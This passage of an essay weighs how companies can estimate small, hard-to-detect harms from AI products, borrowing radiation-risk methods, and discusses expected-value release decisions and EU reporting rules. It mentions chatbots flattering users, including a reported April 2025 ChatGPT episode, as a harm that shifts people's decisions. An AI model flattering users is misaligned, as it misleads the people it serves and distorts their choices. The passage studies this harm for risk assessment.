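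According to *Radiation Exposure and Lifetime Attributable Risk of Cancer Incidence and Mortality*, the main American advisory council on radiation calls the risks of low doses small and uncertain, but still supports using the linear model to set safety rules because no better model is available.

The chance that a dose might be below a safe threshold reduces the expected risk but doesn't remove it. If that chance is p, Land multiplies the expected risk by 1 − p, so an even chance that the dose is harmless halves the expected risk.

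### Extrapolation from larger doses of AI

To use this method for AI, a company would need a way to vary the dose, a measurement at a high dose, and a reason to think the harm shrinks in proportion to the dose. The shopping agent with the $5 fault meets these conditions. The fault occurs in 1% of purchases, so the company could test a version that makes the mistake every time and refund the losses.

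That test would need only about 6,300 people per group to detect the $5 loss, and the refunds would cost about $31,000. Dividing the result by 100 would estimate the normal loss with a standard error of 1.8 cents, compared with 6.3 cents for the experiment on all 10 million users. This division assumes proportionality, which is safe here because each overpayment is separate from the others.

Inspecting purchases would be cheaper still. Extrapolation would be more valuable for harms that records do not show, such as the effect of flattery on people's decisions. A company could vary the share of a chatbot's replies that flatter the user, but the harm might not be proportional to that share, for several reasons:

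- **Repetition.** If flattery changes people's decisions only when it accumulates, a linear estimate would exaggerate the harm at low doses.
- **Recognition.** People may notice heavy flattery and stop trusting the chatbot, as some ChatGPT users did in April 2025. Subtle flattery could then do more harm than a linear estimate suggests.
- **Vulnerable users.** Suppose constant flattery harms 3% of users, including 1% who are so vulnerable that a tenth as much would harm them too. If the harm to the other 2% is proportional to the dose, a tenth of the flattery harms 1.2% of users. The linear estimate is 0.3%.

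Brenner and colleagues describe the same problem for people who are unusually sensitive to radiation. *Breast cancer incidence and mortality in population studies of radiation exposure* reports that the risk from radiation depends on the dose rate, the length of exposure and the person's age, as well as the total dose. Likewise, a hundred flattering replies in one week may affect someone differently from a hundred over a year.

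Brenner and colleagues can explain why separate electron tracks should act independently. The biggest gap is that nobody has a comparable account of how a chatbot's replies affect a person's beliefs. A high-dose experiment would also deliberately expose people to a suspected harm. And a company cannot make up for a bad decision as easily as it can refund an overpayment.

### The case for tolerance

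If every possible harm too small to detect were a reason to stop, no company could release anything. A test that finds no difference is as compatible with a small benefit as with a small harm. A tiny imagined harm from a new product is a reason for caution only if it is more likely, or larger, than the benefits that are just as easy to imagine.

Strict precaution can also keep useful products from people. In the Swedish mammography trial, the best estimate was that AI support reduced interval cancers, but a rule requiring evidence that ruled out a 10% increase would have blocked its use.

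A company can weigh an undetectable harm against an undetectable benefit by their expected values. Suppose an upgrade to the shopping agent may make it overpay slightly but may also save users a few seconds. Judging by earlier upgrades, the company makes these estimates, and it treats the two effects as independent:

| Possible effect | Probability | Monthly value per user, if real | Expected monthly total |
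|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 40% | 5-cent loss | $200,000 loss |
| Time saved | 50% | 6-cent gain | $300,000 gain |

The upgrade has an expected net benefit of $100,000 a month, so releasing it is better than blocking it. Blocking it would be better if the probability of higher prices were above 60%. A month-long experiment on all 10 million users would probably detect neither effect.

The company can do better by looking for the overpayments directly. Reviewing 10,000 purchases at a minute each takes about 167 hours, which costs $5,000 at $30 an hour. If reviewers can reliably tell whether the agent overpays, the company can release the upgrade only when it does not. The chance that it does not is 60%, and the expected benefit is then 3 cents per user, so the plan has an expected value of $180,000 a month. The one-time $5,000 review adds $80,000 a month of that value.

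The probabilities are the weak part of this calculation. A company that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to choose low probabilities of harm, and a test of outcomes is unlikely to correct them. Land describes a similar conflict over radiation. People exposed to it care about how bad the risk could be, while those who would pay to reduce it ask whether anyone can prove the risk exists. If the company published its estimates before release, outsiders could at least challenge them.

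Some philosophers also dispute adding up cents across millions of people, because they deny that many trivial losses can outweigh one person's serious suffering. That objection is weak here because the harm and the benefit are both small and affect the same users.

### Legal triggers in the European Union

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers generally report serious incidents one by one. For less serious incidents and expected side effects, Article 88 requires them to report a statistically significant increase in frequency or severity that could substantially change the balance of benefits and risks. They set out their statistical method and observation period in a surveillance plan.

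This trigger is more sensitive when there are more incidents. Suppose a manufacturer expects 100 minor incidents a year and uses a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the true rate rises by 10%, the test has about a one in four chance of showing a significant increase. A manufacturer that expects 10,000 incidents would almost certainly detect the same rise. The rule is therefore less strict for companies with few customers or incomplete records.

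The EU AI Act has no equivalent statistical trigger. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

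A shopping agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, and losing 5 cents is not a serious incident. Even when the Act covers a system, the data the provider collects may not be enough to detect a small harm.

A regulator could instead require companies to pass a non-inferiority test. Poor data would then count against the company, giving it a reason to collect better data. But the rule would also keep some harmless products off the market because their makers could not afford a large enough test.
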